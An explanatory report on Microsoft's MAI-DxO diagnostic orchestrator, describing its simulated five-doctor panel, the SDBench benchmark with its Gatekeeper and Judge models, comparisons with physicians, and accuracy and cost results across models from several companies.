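# How much MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic AI, depends on general-purpose models such as o3, Gemini and Claude

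## What is MAI-DxO, and how was it tested?

MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is an experimental computer system for diagnosing difficult medical cases. It directs a language model to question a patient, order tests and name a disease. Microsoft wrote the directing software, but other companies made the models. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two general-purpose models built by OpenAI. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, much of the improvement in Microsoft's study came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's software added to it.

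Microsoft calls the system a step toward "medical superintelligence", its term for AI that far exceeds doctors at medical tasks. The term suggests a superhuman ability limited to medicine. It is less clear why the ability would be limited to medicine if most of it comes from a model that can write software or draft a contract equally well.

### Models, weights and orchestration

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it with an automatic procedure that goes through a huge amount of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that text well. Further training makes the model able to follow instructions and work through problems. The weights hold the model's abilities, such as recalling the signs of a rare tumour or finding a fault in computer code, and they do not change when a user types in a question.

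A general-purpose model is a language model trained on broad data for many kinds of task. Examples are OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and the group changes within months. When Microsoft first reported on MAI-DxO in mid-2025, o3 was a frontier model, but it no longer is.

Microsoft adds a layer called orchestration, which consists of prompts (written instructions to the model), roles for the model to play, and control steps that decide what happens next. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's first announcement of the system, compares an orchestrator to a conductor. In MAI-DxO, a single underlying model plays a panel of five doctors who debate each move. Orchestration doesn't change the model's weights. The prompts set out roles and rules,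 which include some clinical method because physicians helped Microsoft design the panel, but the knowledge of diseases has to come from the underlying model.

Microsoft also designed the system to run on any sufficiently capable language model. The developers worked mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then ran the system on models from six families.

### From preprint to *Science*

Computer scientists have worked on step-by-step diagnosis for more than half a century. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the first full paper on MAI-DxO, traces this work from a 1968 program for kidney disease to later ones for pathology and trauma care. Those programs used probabilities linking each finding to each disease. Experts had to supply these probabilities, and the labour this took kept the programs from spreading.

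Language models pick up much of that knowledge in general training, and for some years researchers tested them mainly on exams. According to King and Nori, such models took three years to reach near-perfect scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. But a multiple-choice question contains the relevant facts and includes the right answer among the options. Earlier studies that used hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* also gave the model a full summary at the start, whereas a doctor in a hospital hears a complaint and has to find out the rest.

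Microsoft announced MAI-DxO on 30 June 2025 and released the paper by Nori and colleagues alongside the announcement as a preprint, before outside experts had reviewed it. In the announcement, King and Nori reported that the system, using o3, solved 85.5% of the journal's cases, compared with 20% for practising doctors. They also described it as a research demonstration not approved for clinical use.

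The journal *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026 under the same title, with the system's name shortened to DxO. Microsoft AI published a second announcement that day, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI and a co-author of the paper, called the result an important step toward medical superintelligence. The new version added newer underlying models, a second set of cases from emergency departments, and doctors who could look things up.

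### How a case runs in SDBench

Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which it built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 as records of the Massachusetts General Hospital. The journal picks such cases because they are hard and instructive. The final diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour.

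The diagnostician, human or machine, starts each case with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs had not helped her. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers the requests. In the preprint, this was o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, working under rules that physicians devised. It reports only what a real doctor could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, and it doesn't interpret results. It rejects vague requests, so a diagnostician has to order a complete blood count, for example, rather than "blood work".

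In pilot runs, doctors and models often requested information that the published case didn't include. The Gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available, but this showed the diagnostician which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. The developers therefore changed the Gatekeeper so that, when information is missing, it now makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

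A diagnosis can depend heavily on these invented results, as one case that Nori and colleagues print as a transcript shows. On 26 June 2025 the journal published the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and the team ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, too early for any model to have trained on the article. MAI-DxO first asked three rounds of five questions. It then listed three candidates, led by IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens and scars tissue, and ordered the blood test for it. The file had no such test, so the Gatekeeper invented a normal value. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of certain immune cells, to the top of its list, wrote down which pattern in a tissue sample would prove it, and ordered the biopsy. The Gatekeeper also invented the biopsy result, which matched that pattern.

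The Gatekeeper has the published diagnosis on file when it invents a test result, so the result may well be cleaner than a real laboratory's. Microsoft had a panel of physicians review 508 Gatekeeper responses, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possibly improper but, after discussion, found that none had leaked the diagnosis. They were checking for hints, unrequested findings and results given too early, not for results that were too clean. Doctors and models faced the same Gatekeeper, so this weakness matters more for their absolute scores than for the gap between the two groups.

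Everything also passed through text. A scan arrived as a written finding, and nobody, human or machine, had to read an image.

### Grades and prices

Once the diagnostician commits, another language model, the Judge, compares the answer with the published diagnosis. It has the case file and a rubric that physicians wrote, and it looks at the core disease, its cause, its site in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing. The grades run from 1 to 5:

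- 5: the same diagnosis as the published one, or a more specific form of it
- 4: the right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly off
- 3: the right general category, with a major error, or a correct diagnosis with an unrelated one beside it
- 2: a superficial resemblance that would misdirect the work-up
- 1: no meaningful overlap

Microsoft counts a score of 4 or 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's care would stay largely the same. In all the results, "accuracy" means the share of cases that scored 4 or 5.

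The preprint's Judge was o3. MAI-DxO's best runs in 2025 also used o3, so in those runs o3 graded diagnoses that o3 had produced, based on evidence that o4-mini had supplied. To check whether the Judge was too lenient, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses, 56 from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human doctors. Their agreement with the Judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa), was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians and the Judge disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the Judge was too strict. The Judge does not seem to have been lenient toward o3's diagnoses, though the sample was small and the physicians worked for Microsoft.

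Microsoft has since released the benchmark's code. The code's page, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains that the chosen configuration fixes the Gatekeeper and the Judge, while the user tests a diagnostician and its underlying model. A score therefore depends on the configuration as well as the system being tested. Researchers need a licence to run the journal's cases, but the download includes five invented cases for trying out the software.

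SDBench also puts a price on every case, mainly to penalise a diagnostician who orders every test. It charges a flat $300 for each doctor's visit, which covers all questions and physical examination until the diagnostician orders a test. To price a test, a language model translates the free-text order into standard US billing codes, and the system looks these up in a large US health system's 2023 price table. That worked for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest. The totals are based on American prices and leave out many costs, such as a specialist's time writing up a scan or a patient's travel. Nori and colleagues call them first-order approximations. They are useful for comparing diagnosticians but are a poor guide to what a hospital would pay.

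### The comparison with doctors

For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They used a chat window to question the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or the number of tests, and did not learn whether their answers were right. Their cases were the 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025, which the developers had avoided looking at until MAI-DxO's design was final.

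The doctors completed 764 diagnoses, about 36 each, and got 19.9% of them right. The best doctor got 41% right. On average, they spent just under 12 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests, at a total cost of $2,963 per case.

The headline figure for MAI-DxO covers all 304 cases, so the two percentages in the 2025 announcement do not describe the same set. This matters less than it might. A run of MAI-DxO with o3 on the doctors' 56 cases scored 83.9%, and the models in general did somewhat better on those cases than on the whole collection. Most of the 56 also appeared after the training data of the tested models ended, which makes it unlikely that the models were reciting remembered articles. (That safeguard wears out. A newer model's training data can reach past 2025, and then the same cases no longer count as unseen.)

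Doctors also made one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. When the team limited MAI-DxO to single requests on the 56 cases, its accuracy did not change and its costs fell.

MAI-DxO's highest accuracy and its saving over doctors came from different configurations. With o3 and a budget, it reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 a case, roughly a fifth less than the doctors spent. The 85.5% accuracy came from the ensemble, which runs several panels on each case and combines their answers. The ensemble cost $7,184 a case, well over twice the doctors' figure. King and Nori's announcement puts the higher accuracy and the lower cost side by side, so a reader could easily take them for one result.

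The more serious objection is that Microsoft barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and every other online source of medical information. It did so because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But King and Nori concede that doctors in ordinary practice may consult colleagues, textbooks and AI tools. A generalist working from memory on cases that a journal selected for difficulty is a weak baseline.

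The *Science* version partly addressed this. 박 (2026) gives the new figures in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. Generalists without references solved 22% of the journal's cases, close to the preprint's result. Those who could use textbooks and internet searches solved 36%, and MAI-DxO solved 83%. Access to references cut the system's lead from a factor of about 3.7 to about 2.3, so a fair part of the original "four times" ratio reflected the test conditions. Even with references, doctors trailed by 47 percentage points. On the emergency-department cases, which are closer to everyday medicine, doctors scored 47% and the system 80%.

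Neither version compared MAI-DxO with specialists or with teams. In a hospital, a generalist would refer a patient like those in the journal to, say, an oncologist or a rheumatologist, and several departments might confer. 박 relays this objection from the technology news site TechCrunch, and Nori and colleagues had already raised the matter in the preprint. They asked whether such a system should be compared with an individual doctor or with a whole hospital's generalists and specialists, and left the question open. They attribute the result to a frontier model's ability to combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth, which no single person can do. If that is right, the test compared something like a whole staff's knowledge with one doctor's at a time, and the outcome is not very surprising. The test supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist on hard cases, but showing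 that it outperforms generalists and specialists working together would need a different experiment.

The other large gap is the lack of healthy patients. All 304 journal cases involve a disease, usually an unusual one, and none involves a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint that will pass by itself. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, in which a system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. A diagnostician inclined to suspect rare illnesses is not penalized on such a benchmark, but in a family practice, where most coughs are harmless, the same inclination would send healthy people for biopsies. The emergency cases may ease the concern about rarity, but according to 박 they consist of hospital admissions, so they do not include healthy patients either.

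All of these figures come from simulation and don't show what happens to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients in the emergency department and wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

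## What does the orchestrator do, and what does the underlying model do?

MAI-DxO works through each of these simulated cases in rounds. A round starts from everything the Gatekeeper has revealed so far and ends with one move, such as a set of questions or an order for tests. To choose the move, the underlying model writes out a discussion among its five doctors, whose roles Nori and colleagues describe:

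- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, ranked by probability, and revises it after each new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, by pointing to evidence that doesn't fit and proposing tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same answer, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
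- Dr. Checklist works silently, checking that the names of tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

Dr. Challenger's role is to counter anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression and interpret later evidence as supporting it. Doctors are prone to it, and Nori and colleagues saw signs of it in o3 when the model worked without the panel.

### A round in practice

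These debates can take up only a few lines of text, as in the transcript for the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The model ranked IgG4-related disease first, ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma, and named the IgG4 blood test as the decisive one. As Dr. Test-Chooser, it added routine blood tests and two markers of inflammation, since one blood draw would cover them all. As Dr. Challenger, it noted that disease in the bones would point to Erdheim-Chester instead, but accepted that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. As Dr. Stewardship, it found no duplicates and approved the order.

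Nori and colleagues call this procedure a "Chain of Debate". It must end with the panel agreeing to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. The panel may commit only if its certainty exceeds a threshold, but the preprint doesn't give the value.

Before MAI-DxO orders tests, an optional budget tracker can estimate the cost of the case so far and of each proposed test, and the panel can then cancel a test. The tracker is a separate call to a language model.

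When the model commits to a diagnosis, the orchestrator also runs a final check by sending it a prepared set of questions: is it sure, has it considered the alternatives, and could another test confirm the diagnosis or rule it out? The message includes a recommendation to favor questions and cheaper tests over expensive ones. In the woman's case, the model repeated its answer and the case ended.

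According to Nori and colleagues, Dr. Hypothesis updates its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner". Bayes' rule says how far a new finding should shift belief between competing explanations. For a disease D and a finding F,

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / P(F)

Updating the probabilities means multiplying each disease's current probability by the share of patients with that disease who would show the finding, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel gave IgG4-related disease 50%, Erdheim-Chester disease 30% and lymphoma 20%. The IgG4 test then comes back normal, which happens in 30% of patients with IgG4-related disease and 90% of patients with either of the others. The products are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.18, which rescale to 25% for IgG4-related disease, 45% for Erdheim-Chester disease and 30% for lymphoma. The model's list changed to the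 same order after the normal result.

The arithmetic is easy once the 30% and the 90% are known. Experts supplied such figures for the older diagnostic programs, but in MAI-DxO the underlying model has to supply them. The printed transcript gives the ranking without percentages, and Nori and colleagues describe no separate program that does the calculation. So "Bayesian" is probably best read as an instruction to the model, which may follow it only roughly.

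### The five configurations

Microsoft tested the system in five configurations. They share one structure, with parts of it switched on or off:

- Instant answer: the panel names a disease from the opening two or three sentences, with no questions or tests.
- Questions only: the panel can question the patient but can't order tests, so every case costs the same as one doctor's visit.
- Budgeted: the panel can order tests up to a maximum budget, with the tracker switched on.
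- Unconstrained: the full panel works without a tracker or a spending limit, although Dr. Stewardship still objects to wasteful tests.
- Ensemble: several unconstrained panels work on the same case independently, and a further panel selects the best of their diagnoses.

The ensemble's cost includes every test that any of its panels ordered, adjusted for duplicates. A real patient would have to undergo all of them, even a biopsy that only one panel ordered. The ensemble is therefore more useful for finding out how accurate the method can get than for treating patients.

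Nori and colleagues estimate that the computing costs about 15 cents a case with o3. The study's dollar figures are the cost of visits and tests, although Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, describes them as the cost of running the AI.

None of the five configurations removes an individual role, so comparing them can show what a budget or an extra panel does, but not whether the system would do worse without, say, Dr. Challenger. The evidence for what each role contributes comes from the researchers' own reading of individual cases.

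### One model at a time

Some press reports gave the impression that MAI-DxO consults several companies' models about the same patient. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, described an orchestrator that "integrates models such as GPT, Claude, and Gemini". Ashcroft's *Microsoft says AI can outperform doctors when it comes to complex illnesses* described an engine "drawing on multiple leading AI models".

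In the preprint, a single language model plays all five doctors. Microsoft ran the system with one model after another and scored each separately. For the main comparison with human doctors, Nori and colleagues used o3 in every configuration, so even the ensemble combined several runs of o3 and included no other company's model.

Microsoft's announcement may have caused some of the confusion. Right after introducing MAI-DxO as a panel of physicians with diverse approaches, King and Nori wrote that "orchestrating multiple language models will be critical" to managing complex clinical work. This is a prediction about what medicine will need, but its placement makes it read like a description of the system. A diagram caption in the same announcement describes the orchestrator more exactly, as turning "any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians".

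The benchmark also uses models of its own. For instance, when Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with Gemini, Gemini played the doctors and made the diagnosis, while two OpenAI models served as the Gatekeeper and the Judge.

The *Science* version seems to keep this design. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes a simulated panel of experts that first asks about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. Сизов writes of several AI "agents" acting as a panel. An agent here is a language model with a role and some means of acting, and one model can play many agents at once. Сизов also reproduces a Microsoft chart comparing each model's accuracy with and without the orchestration, which makes sense only if the models worked separately. Neither report mentions a panel that mixes models.

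The same underlying model plays all five doctors in MAI-DxO, so they share the same gaps in knowledge. Dr. Challenger can flag a finding that doesn't fit the leading diagnosis, but can't suggest the disease that does fit if the model never learned about it. The panel is therefore better at correcting hasty reasoning than at making up for missing knowledge. A panel that combined GPT, Claude and Gemini would depend less on any one model, because one might correct another's mistake and the system could keep working if one became unavailable.

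Another error is Mikhail's (2025) statement, in the *Fortune* article *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times*, that MAI-DxO "is trained using the standard Medical Licensing Examination". Microsoft didn't train the system on the exam or on anything else. King and Nori mention the exam only as an older test of medical AI. If Mikhail were right, Microsoft would have added medical knowledge of its own, and the system would be closer to a specialised medical model.

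### The division of labour

The underlying model generates the candidate diseases, estimates how likely each one is, supplies the knowledge of which tests exist and interprets the results. The orchestrator sets the order of work. It makes the model keep a list of candidates, look for evidence against the leading one, consider the price of each test and reconsider before it commits to a diagnosis.

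The transcript shows that much of the medical reasoning is left to the model. When the model ordered the biopsy, it chose the thickened tissue around the kidney or the aorta and named five proteins for the laboratory to look for. It also ordered X-rays of the thigh and shin bones, because Erdheim-Chester disease often leaves a symmetrical pattern there and lymphoma seldom does. The description of Dr. Test-Chooser calls for tests that distinguish between the candidate diagnoses, but the model needs medical knowledge to identify those tests.

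In the transcript, Dr. Stewardship also cited a "tissue-proof rule" when approving the biopsy, which suggests that the prompts include an instruction to examine tissue before settling on certain diagnoses. The preprint includes the full baseline prompt but not the panel's prompts, so it's hard to say how many such rules there are. But a model can only apply such a rule if it already knows which tissue to take and what to look for in it.

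The orchestration is a set of written instructions that needs a model to carry them out. A model can attempt a diagnosis without the orchestration, and Microsoft tested every model this way, using a short baseline prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is a diagnostic assistant, shows it how to mark questions, tests and a final diagnosis, and asks it to make sure it requests "enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis". It doesn't ask for a list of candidate diagnoses or mention cost.

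Instructions can raise a model's accuracy without teaching it anything. Nori and colleagues suggest that this happens because of habits the model picks up in the later stages of training, when developers prepare it for general use. With only a short prompt, the model may follow those habits in a setting they don't suit, and the panel's rules may override them. For weaker models, they suggest, the rules also provide a structure for medical reasoning that the models don't maintain well alone. Both ideas are plausible, but Nori and colleagues don't test either directly in the preprint.

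The orchestration can also fit some models or cases better than others. Nori and colleagues point out that prompts can fit a system too closely to its development cases, even if its weights don't change. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 cases that the developers had held back. The runs with other companies' models similarly test whether the prompts suit only GPT-4.1, the model used for most of the development.

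### The hand-sanitizer case

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitizer. With the baseline prompt, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics and ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the case cost $3,431.

MAI-DxO solved the same case for $795. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital, because of when the symptoms began. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted to swallowing some. A blood test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body makes from isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient in some hand sanitizers.

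The table separates the medical knowledge in each step from the procedure around it.

| Step | Medical knowledge, from the model | Procedure, from the orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a poison | Symptoms that start in hospital may come from something the patient took there | List the candidates before ordering tests |
| Asking about hand sanitizer | It contains alcohol, and a patient in withdrawal may drink it | See whether a question could replace an expensive test |
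| Ordering the toxic alcohol test | This test can detect what the patient swallowed | Prefer tests that separate the candidates |
| Reading the result | Raised acetone fits isopropyl alcohol | Revise the list after each finding |
| Committing to the diagnosis | The evidence is strong enough | Meet the certainty threshold and reconsider once |

Both runs used o3, so the relevant facts about hand sanitizer and acetone were available in both, but the model didn't use them in the baseline run. This is good evidence that a procedure can draw out knowledge a model would otherwise leave unused.

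However, this is only one case, which Nori and colleagues chose as an illustration from those where MAI-DxO and baseline o3 disagreed. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so baseline o3 might have done better on a second run. Across all 304 cases, the unconstrained panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%. Either the panel corrected fairly few wrong answers, or it also made nearly as many right answers wrong.

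The gap in cost also needs careful interpretation, because the baseline prompt told o3 to request enough tests and gave it no reason to keep costs down. Adding a sentence about cost might have saved some of the $3,431 without a simulated panel of doctors, but the preprint reports no run with such a prompt.

### Questions before tests

In the hand-sanitizer case, the saving came from asking a question early. Nori and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read through other cases. As well as rejecting expensive tests, Dr. Stewardship made the panel consider whether it could get the same information more cheaply, particularly by asking the patient.

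In the case of the 63-year-old woman, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions before ordering its first test, more than twice the doctors' average for an entire case. The ratio means little because it compares a single transcript with an average, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. MAI-DxO could send its questions in batches, whereas a person gets tired of typing them one at a time. Microsoft had also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as they could.

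SDBench's prices also favour long questioning. Each visit has a flat fee, so extra questions are free, while even a cheap blood test adds to the bill. A real clinic would have to pay for the extra time. The Gatekeeper also gives answers more readily than a patient on a ward might, because it replies in clinical language like that of a medical record. In the hand sanitizer case, a real patient might well have denied drinking it.

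In the third round of the woman's case, MAI-DxO asked whether she had had any imaging in the past few months and what it had shown. The Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI, although it is instructed to withhold imaging results until the diagnostician orders them. Asking about earlier scans is good practice in a hospital, where it can spare the patient a repeat. On SDBench, it can also give one diagnostician for free the results that another pays for by ordering the scans. Nori and colleagues publish only this one full transcript, so it's unclear how much of MAI-DxO's average saving came from answers like this.

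## How did the results differ between o3, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek?

In 2025, Microsoft tested 15 language models from six companies on its benchmark, both alone and with MAI-DxO directing them. Nori and colleagues found that o3 was the most accurate model on its own, at 78.6%. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, helping weaker models most and o3 only slightly. Newer models have since replaced those used in these first measurements of the system. According to IT之家, the later study in *Science* covered models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

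### The models and the baseline prompt

Microsoft tested these models:

- OpenAI: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4.1 in three sizes (full, mini and nano)
- Anthropic: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- xAI: Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini
- Meta: Llama 4 Maverick
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek-R1

Nearly half of the 15 models came from OpenAI, while Meta and DeepSeek had one each, so the results for Llama and DeepSeek each come from a single model. The models also differ in age and size. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from the early months of ChatGPT, whereas o3 was about two months old when Microsoft published its results. Models with "mini" or "nano" in their names are smaller and cheaper. Some of the 15, including o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

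To measure what MAI-DxO added, Microsoft compared each model working from a short baseline prompt with the same model playing the panel of doctors. The Gatekeeper, the Judge and the price list stayed the same. *GraphDx* (2026), a later paper that uses MAI-DxO for comparison, also keeps the simulated patient, the test results and the judge fixed, so that differences in score reflect the design of the diagnostician.

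The baseline prompt is about as long as a short email. Its sample requests are a complete blood count, a chest X-ray, and questions about symptoms and medical history. A model can make several requests in one turn but can't mix questions with tests. Every model received the same wording, which makes the comparison even-handed, but a model that responds badly to it would score below its real ability.

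The two conditions also differed in their limits on questions and tests, which have little to do with simulating a panel of doctors. Microsoft told MAI-DxO to send at most five questions or three tests in a turn. The baseline prompt set no limit, and its sample order ends with "...more tests...", which could easily encourage a model to order more. Some of the baseline models' higher spending may therefore come from longer orders. A baseline run with the same limit would have shown how much, but Nori and colleagues don't report one.

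### Each model on its own

The preprint's text gives exact baseline results for two models, both from OpenAI. o3 correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases (239) at an average cost of $7,850 a case, the highest accuracy and the highest cost of any model. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 49.3% (150) at $2,745 a case.

Nori and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for the whole group and drew a line, called a Pareto frontier, through the models that offered the best trade-offs. Doing better than a model on this line on one measure means accepting a worse result on the other. Models at the low-cost end ordered few tests and solved 30% to 50% of cases, while those at the high-cost end solved 70% to 79% and spent $4,000 to $7,900 a case.

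Even GPT-4o, which was already about a year old and had no panel to guide it, beat the best of the 21 doctors, who got 41% of cases right, and at a lower cost. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, but the models tended to do better on those, so the difference in cases probably doesn't favour GPT-4o.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, and cost less. The text doesn't give the size of the gap, and a small one may not mean much, because all three models used a single prompt, and OpenAI models supplied the evidence and graded the answers. Microsoft's physicians checked the Judge's grading only on diagnoses from doctors and from MAI-DxO with o3, not on answers from Gemini or Claude.

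The order has also changed since 2025 with newer models. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a different test in which models question a patient and use tools, reports correct diagnoses in 90.7% of cases for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Grok-4.7 reached 83.2% and Gemini-3.8-flash 80.8%. Flash is Google's lighter line of models, so these figures don't compare each company's best model.

DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed only 29.4% of the same cases correctly, even though it asked 87.8% of the questions the benchmark treats as essential, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5 (89.9%). It completed only 13.8% of the required tool use, compared with 44.1% for Claude Opus 5. So a model can ask nearly all the right questions and still fail, either because it doesn't gather the other evidence it needs or because it can't interpret what it has.

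In Microsoft's experiment, the more accurate models generally spent more, especially the reasoning models. Nori and colleagues think that a capable model identifies complicated cases, considers more diseases and orders the tests to tell them apart. They call a weaker model's lower spending a "false economy", because such a model considers fewer diseases and so never orders the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

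This account is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation among models that differ in many other ways. A stronger model knows more medicine and might have done better even with the same test results. Also, o3 kept its score at less than a third of the cost once MAI-DxO gave it a budget, so high accuracy did not require high spending.

### What MAI-DxO changed for o3

Microsoft published its most detailed results for o3. The table lists them from lowest to highest accuracy, with case counts calculated from the percentages.

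| Setup, all with o3 | Accuracy | Cases solved, of 304 | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt alone | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | 243 | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

The unconstrained panel solved ten more cases than o3 alone and cost 40% less. The budgeted panel cost about 70% less and solved four more cases than o3 alone, but a difference of four cases in 304 could easily be luck, so it is safer to treat the two as equally accurate. Nori and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as they tightened the budget.

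With o3, MAI-DxO's strongest model, the single panel mainly saved money. The ensemble improved accuracy more clearly, with 21 more correct diagnoses than o3 alone, but it gave up most of the savings. Compared with the budgeted panel, it solved 17 more cases but cost nearly $4,800 more per case, or roughly $86,000 for each additional correct diagnosis at the benchmark's prices.

The comparison between the ensemble and o3 alone is a little uneven because the ensemble made several attempts at each case and chose the best answer, while o3 had only one. Running o3 several times with the baseline prompt and choosing among its answers might also have raised its score, but Nori and colleagues don't report that experiment.

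### The average gain, and the test for chance

Nori and colleagues report that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, or about 33 more correct diagnoses in 304 cases. The unconstrained panel raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, so some other models must have gained more than the average. They describe the gains as "particularly pronounced" for weaker models.

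It is less clear whether this pattern holds for the weakest models. In Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO improved "every model we tested". The preprint has a heading to the same effect, but the sentence beneath it limits the finding to "all sufficiently capable foundation models". The preprint doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or state how many of the 15 models the average includes. The qualification makes sense, because a model has to follow the panel's instructions to benefit from them, and a very weak one may fail to keep track of five roles and a list of candidate diagnoses. If the average excludes such models, it overstates how much MAI-DxO would help the 15 models on average.

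A gain can also come from luck, since a language model may solve a case on one run and miss it on the next. Nori and colleagues checked for this with a one-sided paired permutation test. For each model, the test works as follows:

1. Record whether the model solved each case alone, and whether it solved the same case with MAI-DxO.
2. Suppose that MAI-DxO makes no difference. The two results for any case could then just as well have come out the other way round, so flip a coin for each case and swap its two results if the coin lands heads.
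3. Calculate the gain again from the shuffled results.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled gain is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

A small p-value means that luck alone would rarely produce such a gain. The test is "paired" because it compares results on the same case with and without MAI-DxO, which keeps differences in difficulty between cases from affecting the result. It is "one-sided" because it tests only for improvement, so if MAI-DxO had made a model worse, the result would have been no significant gain.

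Cases with the same result both times don't affect the answer, because swapping two identical results changes nothing. The answer depends on how many cases MAI-DxO won and how many it lost. Suppose it solved ten cases that o3 alone had missed, and lost none. Ten coin flips would all favour MAI-DxO only once in 1,024 tries, or about 0.1% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation. Now suppose it won 30 cases and lost 20. The net gain is still ten, but coin flips would produce a split at least that favourable about 10% of the time.

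For the unconstrained panel, the p-value was below 0.005 for every model except o3 and o4-mini. If the panel had no real effect, chance would produce gains that large less than once in 200 tries. Microsoft tested many models, which makes a fluke more likely, but even 15 tests at that level would produce fewer than 0.1 false positives on average. The gains for Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek are therefore very unlikely to be noise.

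The accuracy gains for o3 and o4-mini were not statistically significant, but their costs fell significantly (p < 0.005). The ensemble's accuracy gain over o3 alone was also statistically significant.

o3's result has a further implication. If the panel had solved ten more cases without losing any, the gain would have been significant, so the panel must also have got some cases wrong that o3 had solved alone. By the usual standard, which counts a p-value below 0.05 as significant, a net gain of ten falls short only if the panel lost at least 11 cases and won at least 21. Nori and colleagues don't give o3's exact p-value or say whether they applied that standard, so the true number of losses may be lower. Still, the debate probably talked o3 out of some correct answers as well as some wrong ones.

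The test compares MAI-DxO with one short prompt, so it doesn't show that a simulated panel is the best way to get the improvement. A longer prompt without simulated doctors might have closed part of the gap.

### Why weaker models gained more

Nori and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because MAI-DxO helps weak and strong models in different ways. In their account, the panel gives a weaker model a structure to work in and keeps it from settling on an answer too early or missing rare diseases. A stronger model can already do most of this, but the panel makes it list the candidate diagnoses in full, rely less on its first idea, and consider cost more.

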